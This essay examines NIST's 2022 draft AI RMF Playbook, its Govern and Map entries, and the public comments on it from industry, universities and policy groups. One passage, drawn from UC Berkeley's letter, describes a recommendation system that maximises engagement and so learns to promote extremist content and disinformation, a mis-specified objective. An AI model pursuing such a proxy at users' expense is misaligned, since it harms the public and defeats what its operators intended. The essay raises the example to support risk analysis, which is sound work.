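# NIST's 2022 Draft AI RMF Playbook and Its Public Comment Round

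## What the Playbook was for and what the August 2022 draft contained

The AI RMF Playbook is an online companion to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The framework lists outcomes for an organisation to reach in managing the risks of its AI systems, and the Playbook suggests ways to reach them. NIST released the first draft of the Playbook for public comment on 18 August 2022, the same day as the second draft of the framework.

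The framework groups its outcomes under four "functions", called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and the August draft of the Playbook had guidance for only Govern and Map. NIST announced in the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) that material on Measure and Manage would follow, and a spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022) confirmed that the agency was still working on it. That material first appeared in January 2023, after the comment round had ended. People who wrote to NIST in September 2022 could therefore judge the advice on setting up policies and on describing a system and its surroundings, but they had only the framework's outcomes for testing a system or dealing with a risk once they had found it.

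### From concept paper to second draft

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement science and technical standards. It does not regulate AI companies. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of a defence authorisation law, directs NIST to develop the AI RMF together with the private and public sectors. NIST had already written a cybersecurity framework and a privacy framework, and it modelled the structure of the AI RMF on them.

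NIST began work with a request for information on 29 July 2021 and a workshop that October. It drew on both for its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), dated 13 December, which proposed a "Core" with three levels. Functions organise risk management at the highest level, and each divides into categories, or groups of related outcomes. Categories divide into subcategories, each a single, more specific outcome. The structure was still mostly empty, as the sample table named some possible categories but left the subcategory column blank. NIST placed Govern last of the four functions to stress that governance has to continue for as long as an AI system is in use.

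The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* followed on 17 March 2022. It had subcategories, and NIST also planned a third part, absent from the concept paper's plans, containing a "Practice Guide" with examples and sample practices. Part 3 was to follow the chapters on motivation and on the Core, but it existed only as a heading in the table of contents, marked "yet to be developed". NIST asked reviewers whether this companion document would be useful and which practices or standards it should include.

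By August the Practice Guide had become the Playbook. In the second draft of the framework, NIST described the Playbook with a sentence it had used for the guide in March, about "sample practices to be considered in carrying out this guidance" before, during and after an AI system's development and deployment. The guide was to have been Part 3 of the framework, but the Playbook was a separate website, which NIST hosted temporarily on GitHub Pages and planned to move to a new Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center. NIST separated the two because it expected to revise the framework "from time-to-time" and wanted the Playbook to be more dynamic, a place where practitioners could add suggestions and learn from one another without waiting for a new edition of the framework.

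### Outcomes and actions

In the second draft, NIST moved Govern to the front. Govern deals with the organisation, and its six categories cover policies, accountability, workforce diversity, whether teams talk openly about risk, how the organisation listens to outsiders, and how it handles third-party software and data. They contain fifteen subcategories. Map deals with a particular AI system and the setting in which people will use it. It has five categories and eighteen subcategories, and someone who has worked through them should know enough to make what NIST calls a "go/no-go decision" about designing, developing or deploying the system. Measure covers analysing and tracking the risks identified in Map, and Manage covers responding to them. NIST allowed users to take the functions in any order once a governance structure was in place, but expected most of them to start with Govern and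 go on to Map. Guidance for those two was therefore a sensible, though incomplete, first instalment.

The subcategories describe outcomes without explaining how to achieve them. Map 1.5, for example, reads in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined." A company can tell from this that it should decide how much risk it will accept, but not who should decide, whether the same limit should apply to a spam filter and a medical device, or what should happen to a system that exceeds the limit. Govern 1.2 similarly calls for organisations to include the characteristics of trustworthy AI in their policies, processes and procedures. The framework lists those characteristics (validity and reliability, safety, fairness, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, and privacy), but a compliance officer still has to decide what the policy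 should contain.

NIST left this gap on purpose. From the concept paper onward, it wanted the framework to be "outcome-focused" and "non-prescriptive", a catalogue that a hospital, a bank and a two-person start-up could all use. Instructions precise enough for one of them would have been wrong for the others. NIST also described the framework as neutral between legal regimes and not a "compliance mechanism". A list of required steps would have fitted poorly with both descriptions. The Playbook could offer concrete steps because nobody had to take them. *NIST AI RMF Playbook Comments*, by Nicholas Kaminski and Brian Haugh of the Institute for Defense Analyses (2022), quotes one of the draft's suggested steps for Govern 1.2: "outline and document risk mapping and measurement processes and standards". This is more specific than the outcome itself, but it still leaves open which processes and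 standards to use.

The second draft is slightly confusing on this division of labour. It introduces the Core as providing "outcomes and actions", but the Core's tables contain only outcomes, so readers had to open the Playbook to find actions.

### One entry taken apart: Map 2.1

The draft Playbook had an entry for each of the thirty-three subcategories in Govern and Map, all in the same format. The law firm Wiley, in Wiley Connect's *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework*, listed five parts: the text of the subcategory, a longer explanation headed "About", a list of "Actions", "Transparency and Documentation", and "References" for further reading.

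Map 2.1, a short entry on defining what an AI system is for, shows the pattern well. Only part of its August wording can be recovered, because a search found no copy of the original website or of the PDF versions that, according to NIST's *Playbook Audit Log*, NIST made available in October 2022. This reconstruction therefore relies on comments that quoted the draft, above all computer scientist Adelin Travers's *Comments on the 2nd draft of the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, which went through the Playbook entry by entry. For parts the comments don't cover, the text NIST later released in *Map* gives an idea of what the draft contained, though NIST had revised it by then.

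The full text of the outcome survives because it is also in the framework. It belongs to the category on classifying the AI system, and it requires a definition of the specific task the system will support and of the "methods used to implement the task", with "classifiers, generative models, recommenders" as examples. NIST added the methods and generative models between March and August. The March version, preserved in a comparison chart from BSA, a trade association for software companies, mentioned the task but no methods and gave recommendation and classification as its examples.

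The explanation comes next. Travers quoted a sentence from the draft under which "AI actors" (the framework's term for people and organisations with an active part in an AI system's life) "should define the technical learning or decision-making task" that the system is designed to accomplish, along with its benefits. Travers did not record which part of the entry the sentence came from, but a nearly identical one opens the "About" text in the later release, so it very probably stood there in August too. The reason given in the later text is that a clear and narrow definition of the task makes it easier to map the benefits and risks. Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. If the bank defines the task as ranking applications for a loan officer to review, it can ask what happens when the ranking is wrong and who would notice. If it writes down only that the model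 "supports lending", the model may end up setting interest rates or credit limits without anyone having considered the consequences.

These letters contain none of the draft wording for the actions. The later release has one action, which is to define and document the system's "existing and potential learning task(s)" together with known assumptions and limitations. This adds little to the outcome, mainly the instruction to write the definition down and the word "potential", which requires the bank in the example to think about uses it has not yet planned.

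Most of the practical detail is in the documentation questions, which an organisation can answer in writing to keep a record of how it managed the risk. One of the draft's questions for Map 2.1, again preserved by Travers, was how the "technical specifications and requirements align with the AI system's goals and objectives". The later entry has that question and four more, which cover how clearly the organisation has defined the specifications, whether it has documented its development and testing methods and their results, what accountability practices it follows in managing data, and how it marks outputs so that people can see that an AI produced them. Some of these are only loosely related to defining a task. An organisation that answered all five would have a fairly full technical file, much more than the paragraph it might have if it took only the suggested action.

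The later release lists references in two groups. The first, beside the documentation questions, covers transparency and includes *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes standard documentation for training data, and an assessment guide from the World Economic Forum. The second, under the heading "References", has only two items, both introductory: an infographic from the Future of Privacy Forum on the range of AI techniques and a web tutorial on machine learning algorithms. The entry for Map 1.1, on a system's purpose and context, has more than twenty references in the same release, most of them research papers, so the depth of support varied a good deal between outcomes.

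### Conditions of use

NIST's *Playbook FAQ* explains how NIST meant people to use the Playbook. The page still has its August 2022 wording and refers to the framework as a draft. Use of both the Playbook and the framework was voluntary. NIST described the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor an ordered list of steps", and it did not expect users to carry out every suggestion or even to read them all. They could take the parts that suited them, and anyone could turn portions of the text into their own internal guidance.

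On the same page, NIST said that the actions were to be "specific but not too granular", so that the Playbook would remain non-prescriptive. NIST did not claim that the actions were comprehensive, and the references were a sample of the literature. Careful drafting could not fully remove the tension between being specific and being non-prescriptive, because the more exactly an action tells an inexperienced organisation what to do, the more it looks like a requirement, which NIST had promised not to write.

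NIST also wanted the material to "stand alone" within each category, so that a person interested only in, say, Map 2 would not have to search the rest of the site. This meant repeating material across categories, and NIST warned readers to expect it. The question about aligning specifications with goals, which Travers quoted from Map 2.1, also appears in that letter under Map 1.3 and Map 3.3. Some of the repetition went further than this aim required. A long question about the risks of acquiring software from vendors appeared under both Govern 6.1 and Govern 6.2, which belong to the same category.

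NIST planned a first full release of the Playbook, covering all four functions, for January 2023, but stated in the FAQ that there would be no "final version". Commenters were therefore joining a process that, at least in principle, had no end date, unlike commenters on an ordinary standard, who have a limited number of chances before the text becomes fixed.

### How the public could comment

NIST asked for a first round of comments by 29 September 2022, six weeks after the release, and planned to take comments at a workshop in October as well. The Playbook and the framework had the same deadline and email address for comments, so many letters cover both. Commenters could write in general terms or propose changes line by line. NIST promised to publish every comment and asked people to leave out personal or sensitive information.

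It put three questions about the Playbook:

1. How useful is it as a complement to the AI RMF?
2. Is the guidance actionable for each of the framework's functions, "especially as related to organization size"?
3. How else might NIST present the first online version, to make it more usable and effective?

Commenters could not fully answer the second question because the draft had no guidance yet for two of the functions. The question's mention of size reflected a concern from March, when NIST acknowledged that small and medium-sized organisations face different difficulties from large ones in putting the framework into practice. The three questions steered commenters toward form and usability, and none asked whether the advice was correct. NIST also invited line edits, however, so criticism of the substance was welcome.

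People could also submit resources for the Playbook to cite, as long as the resources were publicly available on the internet. NIST welcomed material from companies if it was free, and would accept material from non-profits even if readers had to pay for it. Standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, a non-profit that sells its documents, could therefore qualify, but a consultancy could not use the Playbook to advertise a paid product. NIST added that naming a commercial product or company in its guidance would not mean NIST endorsed it.

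The new Resource Center was to cover a wider range of material, including contributions that did not fit an entry in the Playbook. NIST's list of possible subjects included the framework's use in procurement and by smaller organisations, and ways to involve outside communities in assessing risk. NIST hoped eventually to include case studies and reviews of whether the framework was working.

After September, people could still send suggestions for the Playbook at any time, and NIST promised to review and integrate them "on a semi-annual basis". NIST also described a two-part version number. The first part would identify the generation of the AI RMF and all its companion documents, and would increase only when NIST made a major revision to the framework. The second part, after a dot, would increase with any edit to a document. A version control table would give the date and a description of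 each change.

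## Comments on whether the draft was usable

NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, a web page from November 2022, lists 76 submissions. The list combines comments on the framework and the Playbook without showing which letters address which, so readers have to open the letters to find out what people thought of the Playbook.

Companies and trade associations account for about half of the entries. They include Google, Visa and Northrop Grumman, as well as associations for car makers, insurers and record labels. Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union also wrote, as did universities, think tanks, the US Department of Veterans Affairs and a Japanese national research institute. Twenty-one entries appear under the names of individuals, some of whom gave an employer.

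Sixteen of the seventeen letters checked mention the Playbook, and at least thirteen of those give an opinion on how usable the draft was. The exception was Amazon Web Services, which proposed edits only to the framework. Several of the seventeen turned up in searches for the word "Playbook", so a smaller share of the other fifty-nine probably mention it. Workday, a maker of business software, welcomed the release in half a sentence, and Singleton (2022), writing as an individual, sent three very short e-mails, while CTIA (2022), the trade association for the US wireless industry, gave the Playbook a chapter in a twenty-six-page filing.

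### Usefulness beside the framework

NIST asked whether the Playbook was a useful complement to the framework, and the answers were mostly favourable. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), by five researchers in AI safety, security and policy, described the Playbook as clearly useful and praised its documentation questions in particular. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy research group, expected it to become a "go-to" resource because it gave actions, while the framework mostly gave outcomes. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, thought the Playbook would matter most to organisations that did not know what guidance was available.

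Omar Khawaja (2022), chief information security officer at the health company Highmark Health, was less convinced. He had found the framework very helpful, but the Playbook "felt more like a list of controls" than something he could use to plan and carry out the work. In information security, controls are safeguards, so a list of them helps an organisation find which ones it lacks but doesn't tell a team who should do what, or when. Khawaja allowed that this might be because the Playbook was still a draft. That would explain the two missing functions, but the entries for Govern and Map already had all their parts. His e-mail is only a few sentences long and gives no example, so it is hard to analyse his criticism further, though he does seem to be the kind of user NIST wanted.

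Danks and Meier-Hellstern (2022), writing for two computing research bodies in *Response to the Second Draft*, complained that the Playbook mixed desirable end-states with desirable processes. They wanted NIST to make clear which recommendations were goals and which were ways of reaching them. Kaminski and Haugh had a related problem with the labels. They thought the text seemed to call the outcomes "functions".

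### Whether organisations could act on it

Commenters disagreed more sharply about whether the guidance was actionable. UC Berkeley expected it to be actionable for organisations "across a range of sizes", but the letter devotes only one sentence to this, without giving reasons or reporting that anyone had tried the guidance. CSET (2022), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found the guidance "not actionable enough" and cited Map 2.1, the entry on defining an AI system's task, as an example.

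CSET complained that the action in this entry merely restates the outcome, but it appears to have swapped the two labels. The text it calls the action, that the system's task and the methods for carrying it out are defined, is the outcome printed in the framework. Kaminski and Haugh treated it as the outcome when they proposed adding "foundation model" to the examples in its summary statement. The text CSET calls the subcategory begins "Define and document", which is how the draft's actions are worded. The swap doesn't affect CSET's argument, because the two texts overlap either way. CSET therefore also copied out the August wording of the action, which Travers's entry-by-entry comments leave out.

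CSET was slightly unfair to call the action a restatement of the outcome, because the action does add a little. But the entry was worse than a restatement in one respect, because the action leaves out the methods. A company could follow it exactly without recording whether the system uses a classifier or a generative model, and so miss part of the outcome.

CSET suggested two steps instead, defining and documenting the task first and then the method, perhaps choosing both from existing taxonomies. Most of the benefit would come from the taxonomies, because someone who had never categorised an AI system could pick from a list. Kaminski and Haugh, too, wanted this entry to link to a list of common categories. CSET also objected that most of the documentation questions are about whether, or how far, an organisation has done something and don't explain how to do it, though it accepted that such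 questions could be useful.

Still, Map 2.1 is a short entry and there were thirty-two others. Some of the draft was quite definite. In a passage from Map 5.3 that the Federation of American Scientists quoted, NIST tells organisations not to deploy a system, or to decommission it, if the estimated risk exceeds their tolerance. The Federation's own verdict was that the guidance was "generally actionable, but could be improved", and it picked out three actions as too vague:

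- assessing a system's benefits and negative impacts "in relation to trustworthy characteristics"
- "collaboratively" establishing policies on AI systems and data from third parties
- establishing policies that encourage inclusivity and bring new insights into existing practice

These criticisms are fair. A procurement manager who has to write a policy on third-party AI "collaboratively" still doesn't know whom to involve or whether the policy should, for instance, require vendors to disclose the sources of their training data.

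### Tools, examples and priorities

Commenters proposed various ways to fill these gaps. CSET wanted the Playbook to recommend a standard way of accounting for computing power, for example in FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). An organisation could then compare projects and divisions, and track environmental impact and the risks of large models. CSET also asked for sample benchmarks, which are standard tests that put a system's performance in context. An engineering team that trains its own models could adopt the compute metric at once, but it would be of little use to a hospital that buys a finished scheduling tool. Both proposals concern measurement, so they fit better under Measure, which the draft did not cover.

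Microsoft (2022) observed that the Playbook linked to frameworks on accountability and governance, and asked for practical tools to go with them. Its example was the risk matrix (usually a grid of a harm's likelihood against its severity), which safety engineers use to assess large systems. DeepMind's *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft* similarly asked for a collection of the best available tools for evaluating and mitigating risks. DeepMind thought NIST could build on existing comparisons of such tools, since users already faced "choice overload".

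DeepMind and the Federation of American Scientists both wanted case studies. DeepMind's idea was more developed. It suggested using them to show how responsibilities differ along a supply chain, from the people who build a dataset to those who deploy the finished application. This would help with a weakness of general guidance. "Review the data for bias" means something different to a company that collected the data than to one that bought access to somebody else's model and may never see the data.

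NIST had asked specifically about organisation size, and on this point CTIA raised a problem almost opposite to CSET's. An action under Map 1.2 called for interdisciplinary expert teams drawing on law, sociology, psychology, anthropology, public policy, systems design and engineering. This action did more than restate an outcome, but CTIA considered it "highly aspirational" and out of reach for many organisations. CTIA also thought that parts of the draft assumed the user was a large organisation, and it asked for more examples of low-risk systems so that users could see where less effort would be enough.

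NEC Corporation of America (2022), part of the Japanese technology group, wrote that small and mid-sized organisations might have to adopt the recommendations in phases, so it would help them to know which actions were most crucial and in what order to take them. This seems to be the most useful comment anyone made about size. A company with two people to spare for risk management can probably cope with a vague action, but it can't work through thirty-three entries that all appear equally important. Berkeley's optimism about "a range of sizes" doesn't address this difficulty. However, these opinions about smaller organisations all came from a university, a trade association and a subsidiary of a multinational, not from a small company.

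### The website

Commenters agreed most about the format. The August Playbook was a set of web pages with drop-down fields, and CSET thought the number of clicks might be a burden. Even after expanding the fields, a user could see the actions and documentation questions for only one subcategory at a time. CSET wanted to select several subcategories at once, or see a whole category or function in one place. NIST had written each category to stand alone, but users could not read one straight through on the site.

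CSET also questioned the separate tabs for "Actions" and "Transparency and Documentation". It argued that documenting something is itself an action, so the documentation questions could sit among the other steps and the resources on transparency could move to the references. The separation also had a practical drawback, since a user who opened only the "Actions" tab for Map 2.1 would have missed most of the entry's substance.

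The Federation of American Scientists said its staff could not find guidance they had already read, because they couldn't remember which page it was on. It listed navigation among the Playbook's most significant drawbacks, although the same letter calls the Playbook easier to navigate than the framework. These remarks are compatible because the praise compares the site with a long document, while the criticism compares it with other websites. The Federation asked for the whole text on one page that people could search and print. UC Berkeley asked for a single PDF or something equivalent, and ITI asked for a text version alongside the interactive one.

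Sheh, Geappen and Dieteman (2022), in *Response to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, also wanted a PDF because NIST intended to keep revising the Playbook, and anyone citing it could not be sure that later readers would find the same words. They proposed regular snapshots, each with a date and version number. CTIA went further and wanted NIST to publish a "final" Playbook, arguing that a document can be complete at a given moment and still be revised periodically. Dated snapshots would give CTIA most of what it wanted without NIST having to call any version final.

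NIST could have met nearly all of these requests without changing the wording of the guidance. In five of the thirteen letters, commenters asked in some way to see more of the text at once or in another form.

### Versions for different readers

Other suggestions would have taken more work. The Federation of American Scientists suggested a site that would ask users for details such as the size of their organisation, the setting in which they were deploying a system and how much computing power it used, then direct them to a tailored version of the Playbook. The site would warn them that the result was an example, not a definitive answer. The Federation also suggested videos, diagrams and a vote on several mock-ups of the site. DeepMind preferred labels showing which sections were most relevant to which readers.

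ITI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) thought that NIST had aimed the Playbook at technologists, and they called for separate versions, especially one for legal experts and senior executives. Their passages on this are almost identical, and their letters share other wording, so this is better counted as one argument than as two separate findings. The argument is a good one, because Govern deals with policies, accountability and the division of responsibilities, which engineers usually can't settle on their own. Executives and lawyers have the authority to carry out the Govern material, but they won't read it if they can't use it.

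But separate versions would be harder to maintain. NIST planned to review suggestions for the Playbook twice a year, and it would have to make every change in each version and keep the versions consistent. DeepMind's labels would serve much of the same purpose with far less upkeep.

### Detail and obligation

Most of these commenters wanted NIST to add material, but CTIA worried more about how readers would interpret the existing text. It warned that someone who read the Playbook on its own could easily mistake it for a compliance checklist, because the statements that its use was voluntary and flexible were in the framework and the FAQ. CTIA asked NIST to repeat those statements on the Playbook's home page and on each function's page.

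CTIA also objected to "should". It approved of "may" and "can", and of actions that open with a verb, but the explanation for Map 1.5 said that go/no-go decisions "should be incorporated" throughout a system's life, and an action under Map 3.2 said that AI actors "should engage with external stakeholders" when negative impacts were not obvious. Readers who found both kinds of wording might conclude that some of the guidance was firmer than the rest. That is a reasonable point about consistency, but an action that opens with a verb can be about as firm as one that uses "should", as with the instruction in Map 5.3 not to deploy a system.

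Sheh and colleagues, by contrast, asked for the Playbook as a checklist or spreadsheet in which organisations that chose to follow it could log their progress. They thought a version hosted by NIST might show the agency how to improve the text. They also predicted that government agencies, trade standards bodies and insurers would adopt parts of the framework and impose them on others, "rightly or wrongly". If they were right, CTIA had reason to worry, and a ready-made spreadsheet would make it easier for insurers to turn voluntary suggestions into conditions of cover.

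DeepMind warned that too much information might overwhelm readers or make the framework look like a "box-checking compliance exercise", but it also wanted more examples of adequate implementation. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Playbook can add detail without adding obligations. A detailed case study about a bank need not require anything of a hospital, and a risk matrix or a list of task types can also be detailed without being mandatory. CTIA, the commenter most worried about the Playbook being too prescriptive, also wanted it to show the range of ways organisations might apply the framework.

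NEC's request that NIST tell small organisations which actions are most crucial is harder to reconcile with a voluntary text for every sector. NIST would have to rank its suggestions, and readers could easily mistake the top-ranked ones for a minimum standard. The right order also depends on the system. A lender might need to start with its data, while a company that buys all its AI from vendors might need to start with its contracts. NIST could have offered a few sample sequences for different kinds of organisation, which would have given beginners a place to start without setting one order for everybody.

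## Comments on the content of the Govern and Map guidance

CTIA had worried that readers would mistake the Playbook's suggestions for obligations, and two objections to particular questions in Govern came from a similar worry. Other commenters thought parts of the guidance were misleading or left out important risks, and several sent NIST replacement wording.

### Audits and sensitive records

Govern 1.1 deals with legal and regulatory requirements. One of its documentation questions, which began "when auditing an AI system", was whether the organisation had reviewed and documented existing legislation or regulatory guidance. ITI asked NIST to clarify whether organisations were meant to base audits on this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether, and in what circumstances, NIST expected an audit. It also proposed the word "assessment" instead, because AI auditing lacked robust technical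 standards.

The question was badly worded. The framework's outcome for Govern 1.1 doesn't mention audits, so a company that had listed every law covering its hiring software, but had never audited that software, would not have known how to answer. Asking about an "assessment" instead would have fixed this, but the term is looser. An audit usually means that someone independent checks a system against set criteria, while a developer can call almost any review an assessment. NIST could also have deleted the opening words, since the rest of the question makes sense without them.

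ITI objected to a question in Govern 1.2 about how far an organisation's policies "foster public trust and confidence in the use of the AI system". It did not see how this related to the outcome, which is about building the characteristics of trustworthy AI into policies, and it feared that "nefarious actors" could obtain the answers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also thought some information under Govern 1.2 might be unsuitable for release, but it quoted the outcome instead of the question, and it objected because the information was "not firmly tied to concrete risk management goals". Unlike ITI's fear, which is a reason to keep the information confidential, this is a reason not to collect it at all.

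ITI was right that the question is vague, but its security objection is weaker. NIST listed things that organisations "can document", and a company can document something without publishing it, although the heading "Transparency and Documentation" may have suggested otherwise. An answer about public trust would also be of little use to an attacker. A record of a system's knowledge limits, which Map 2.2 calls for, would be far more useful to an attacker, and neither association objected to that.

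A third group of commenters wanted more disclosure. In *Comments from AI Vulnerability Database on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Majumdar, Butters and Cattell wrote for AVID, a volunteer project that collects examples of how AI models and datasets fail. They argued that the vulnerabilities and harms organisations document under Govern and Map should be public. They accepted that companies often can't share details of proprietary models, so they proposed starting with models and datasets that anyone can download. Their template was the National Vulnerability Database, where NIST already publishes software flaws, each with its own identifier and a fixed set of fields.

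Majumdar and colleagues also warned, in their comments on the framework, that explaining how a system reaches its decisions can help people evade it or steal the model, so their position was closer to ITI's than it first appears. A hospital could publish a weakness it found in a freely available model and keep the details of its own installation private. A sentence in the Playbook distinguishing internal records from public ones would have addressed most of ITI's concern.

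### Metrics, overseers and third-party data

Kaminski and Haugh of the Institute for Defense Analyses made the most detailed comments on wording. In its explanation of Govern 1.2, NIST had warned that without policies on trustworthy AI, "risk management can be subjective across the organization". Kaminski and Haugh doubted that policies alone would prevent this. For example, if a lender's policy requires its models to be fair, one team might compare approval rates between groups, while another compares how often the model rejects people who would have repaid. Both teams would be following the policy, but their results would not be comparable.

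They wanted the explanation to say that policies depend on metrics, measurements and tests, and perhaps to mention instrumentation, or building tools into a system to record how it behaves. An action in the same entry already covered measurement processes, so the change would mainly have made the explanation match the action. It would not have told the lender which measure of fairness to use, because that kind of advice belonged in the Measure guidance.

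Kaminski and Haugh objected to the word "firewall" in Govern 2.1. NIST had written that oversight by people other than the developers "creates a firewall between technology development and risk management functions", so that nobody could easily bypass risk management. Kaminski and Haugh agreed that overseers should be independent but thought "firewall" implied that they should also be isolated. Isolation would make oversight worse, because a risk officer who never talks to the developers may not learn that they trained the model on data from a different country, and so may not think to test for the problems this could cause. NIST avoided this implication in Measure 1.3 of the framework, where it called for assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts "who did not serve as front-line developers". Similar wording would have been enough in Govern 2.1.

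Kaminski and Haugh asked for a new action under Govern 6.1, which covers risks from third parties. Organisations would continuously track the lineage of their data, recording where it came from and where they had used it. Map 4.2 already suggested reviewing third-party data for bias, privacy problems and security vulnerabilities, but a review on arrival doesn't show where the data goes afterwards. A retailer might buy a set of household incomes, merge it into its customer records and train three models on the result. If the seller later reports that some of the incomes were wrong, the retailer needs the lineage to know which models to correct. This was one of the most practical suggestions about Govern, and it would also help with audits. However, a small company that buys finished products may never see the data it would need to track.

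They were less persuasive on Govern 1.3, which covers a transparent risk management process. The explanation opened by linking the outcome to the other functions. They thought this contradicted NIST's aim of letting each category stand alone and proposed moving the link to the end, but mentioning a connection doesn't require readers to follow it.

Other comments on Govern were brief. The Federation of American Scientists asked for examples of how an organisation might encourage the "safety-first mindset" in Govern 4.1, including training programmes NIST could cite. Singleton suggested adding privacy to Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, and asked whether Govern 1 should explain that "risks are not bias". Singleton may have meant that bias is only one kind of risk, which would be a fair warning to companies that test only for bias, but the single-line e-mail is too short to confirm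 this.

### Line edits to Map

Most of the edits Kaminski and Haugh proposed for Map concerned what they called "summary statements". These are the outcomes themselves, which NIST could not sensibly change in the Playbook alone because the same wording appeared in the framework.

| Entry | Draft wording | Proposed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.4 | Mission and goals "are understood" | Add "and documented" |
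| Map 1.5 | Risk tolerances "are determined" | Add "and documented" |
| Map 1.6 | "Practices and personnel for design activities enable" engagement with stakeholders | "Practices and personnel for design activities are specified that enable" it |
| Map 2 | "Classification of the AI system is performed" | "Categorization of the AI system is performed" |
| Map 2.1 | Examples are "classifiers, generative models, recommenders" | Add "foundation model" |
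| Map 3.3 | "AI system classification" | "AI system categorization" |

The argument for using "categorization" instead of "classification" is that "classification" has too many meanings. It can refer to government secrecy or to a common AI task, sorting items into classes. The draft's "Classification" category could cause confusion, since a company following it might find that its system is a classifier.

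The words "and documented" matter for Map 1.5 because, if a company never writes down how much risk it will accept, managers can later move the limit to fit a system they want to launch. Eleven of the eighteen Map outcomes in the framework already called for documentation. Kaminski and Haugh wanted it in two of the remaining seven, and their reasoning would apply to at least some of the others, such as Map 1.3, which covers the business value of a system.

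They also wanted Map 1.4 to come before Map 1.3, because an organisation can hardly judge a system's business value before it understands its own mission and its goals for the technology. This is sensible, though NIST did not intend the entries as ordered steps. They found the statement in Map 1.2 that "opportunities for interdisciplinary collaboration are prioritized" ambiguous. It could mean ranking those opportunities against each other, which they thought reasonable if NIST made that clear, or putting collaboration ahead of everything else, which they thought went too far.

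Kaminski and Haugh reported that the outcome for Map 2.3 was missing the word "those" before "related to". The word appears in the framework NIST released the same day, so NIST probably dropped it when copying the text to the website.

Kaminski and Haugh described a foundation model as one that can handle several tasks itself or that developers can fine-tune for them, but Map 2.1 asks for "the specific task" a system will support. A company that answered "foundation model" would identify the kind of model but not its task. UC Berkeley addressed this more directly by asking NIST to use plurals such as "uses", "purposes" and "tasks" throughout its AI RMF documents, or to add notes to the same effect. It gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, as one example of a system for which listing a single intended use could hide both benefits and risks. Plural wording would let a company list drafting letters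 and summarising complaints as separate tasks and assess each one.

### AI that doesn't learn from large datasets

Kaminski and Haugh thought the Playbook and the framework were "too narrowly focused on current AI trends using deep learning with large datasets". They listed eleven other approaches, including symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and concepts, and case-based reasoning, which solves a problem by adapting the solution to an earlier one. Such systems can also be biased, because their builders choose which experts and sources to rely on. If a benefits agency writes its eligibility rules after interviewing only caseworkers from cities, the rules may handle farmers' irregular incomes badly. Asking about training data would not reveal this problem, because the system has no training data.

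Sheh and colleagues made the same complaint about the framework and would have accepted a statement that it did not fully cover these systems. Their comments on the Playbook itself were only about its format, but they also proposed edits to several outcomes that would have carried over into the Playbook. For Map 3.3, they wanted an organisation to consider a system's technical capability when setting its scope, because a scope that makes business sense may not be technically possible.

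The complaint is fair, but it applies more to the examples than to the outcomes. An agency with a rule-based system can still record the system's purpose, limits and likely costs under Map. NIST could have partly addressed the complaint by adding questions about how the builders chose their experts and checked the rules.

### Bad objectives and unplanned uses

One action under Map 1.1 was for organisations to consider a system's intended tasks "along with unanticipated purposes". UC Berkeley approved of this but wanted NIST to add a question about "what unintended perverse or adverse behaviors could be incentivized" by the objective the developers give the system. The answers would go into the list of impacts under Map 5.1.

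Its example came from *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a 2021 paper by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner. A social media company wants to show people posts they will value, and it trains a recommendation system to maximise engagement, which it can measure through clicks or viewing time. The system may learn that extremist content and disinformation hold attention and recommend more of them. It has then met an objective that was a poor substitute for what the company wanted, a problem researchers call mis-specification. A company following the original action could easily have missed this problem, because it is using the system for the purpose it planned. A question about the objective would prompt the company to consider, before training the system, what else raises engagement.

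UC Berkeley also wanted organisations to look for uses they had not planned, both beneficial ones and "misuse/abuse cases". It offered several pages of text for Map 1.1 or Map 5.1, adapted from *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), a paper by four of the letter's five signatories. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Early in the project, staff identify other uses that the organisation or its customers might pursue, by brainstorming and by looking at what similar systems do.
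2. At every major stage, from planning to decommissioning, a group that includes security staff looks for ways to misuse the system. It can draw on published catalogues of attacks or use a red team, whose members try to break or abuse the system themselves.
3. For each misuse, the group records whether an attacker would be attacking the system or using it to attack someone else.
4. The organisation assesses the plausible new uses, adds the misuses to its risk records, and repeats the exercise at planned milestones or at least once a year.

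The third step's distinction is useful because the two kinds of misuse need different defences. If a fraudster tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing account details, the bank has to protect the chatbot. If the fraudster uses a text generator to write convincing e-mails to the bank's customers, the generator is working as designed, and its developer has to consider who can use it.

ITI likewise asked NIST to cover foreseeable unintended uses in the Map function, so the idea had support from industry as well as from safety researchers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a related demand in the framework, assessing unintended impacts, could become "a resource-intensive process with no concrete outcome". A search for every possible misuse would never end, but Berkeley limited its proposal to "reasonably foreseeable" ones. Its full procedure would still be too much for a two-person company,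 which might do better to spend an afternoon on the first two steps. Berkeley's more modest alternative, listing the paper among the references, would probably have helped such companies very little, since they would have had to find the relevant pages themselves.

### Harm to society as a whole

Under Map 5.1, organisations should identify impacts on society as well as on individuals, and UC Berkeley wanted NIST to explain what to look for. It suggested questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as how someone could use a system for surveillance or how displacing workers might affect their standard of living. It also listed factors that could make harm severe on a national scale, including many copies of a system failing together in critical infrastructure, the same bias affecting a large part of the population, and a general-purpose model having many dangerous uses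 beyond the intended one.

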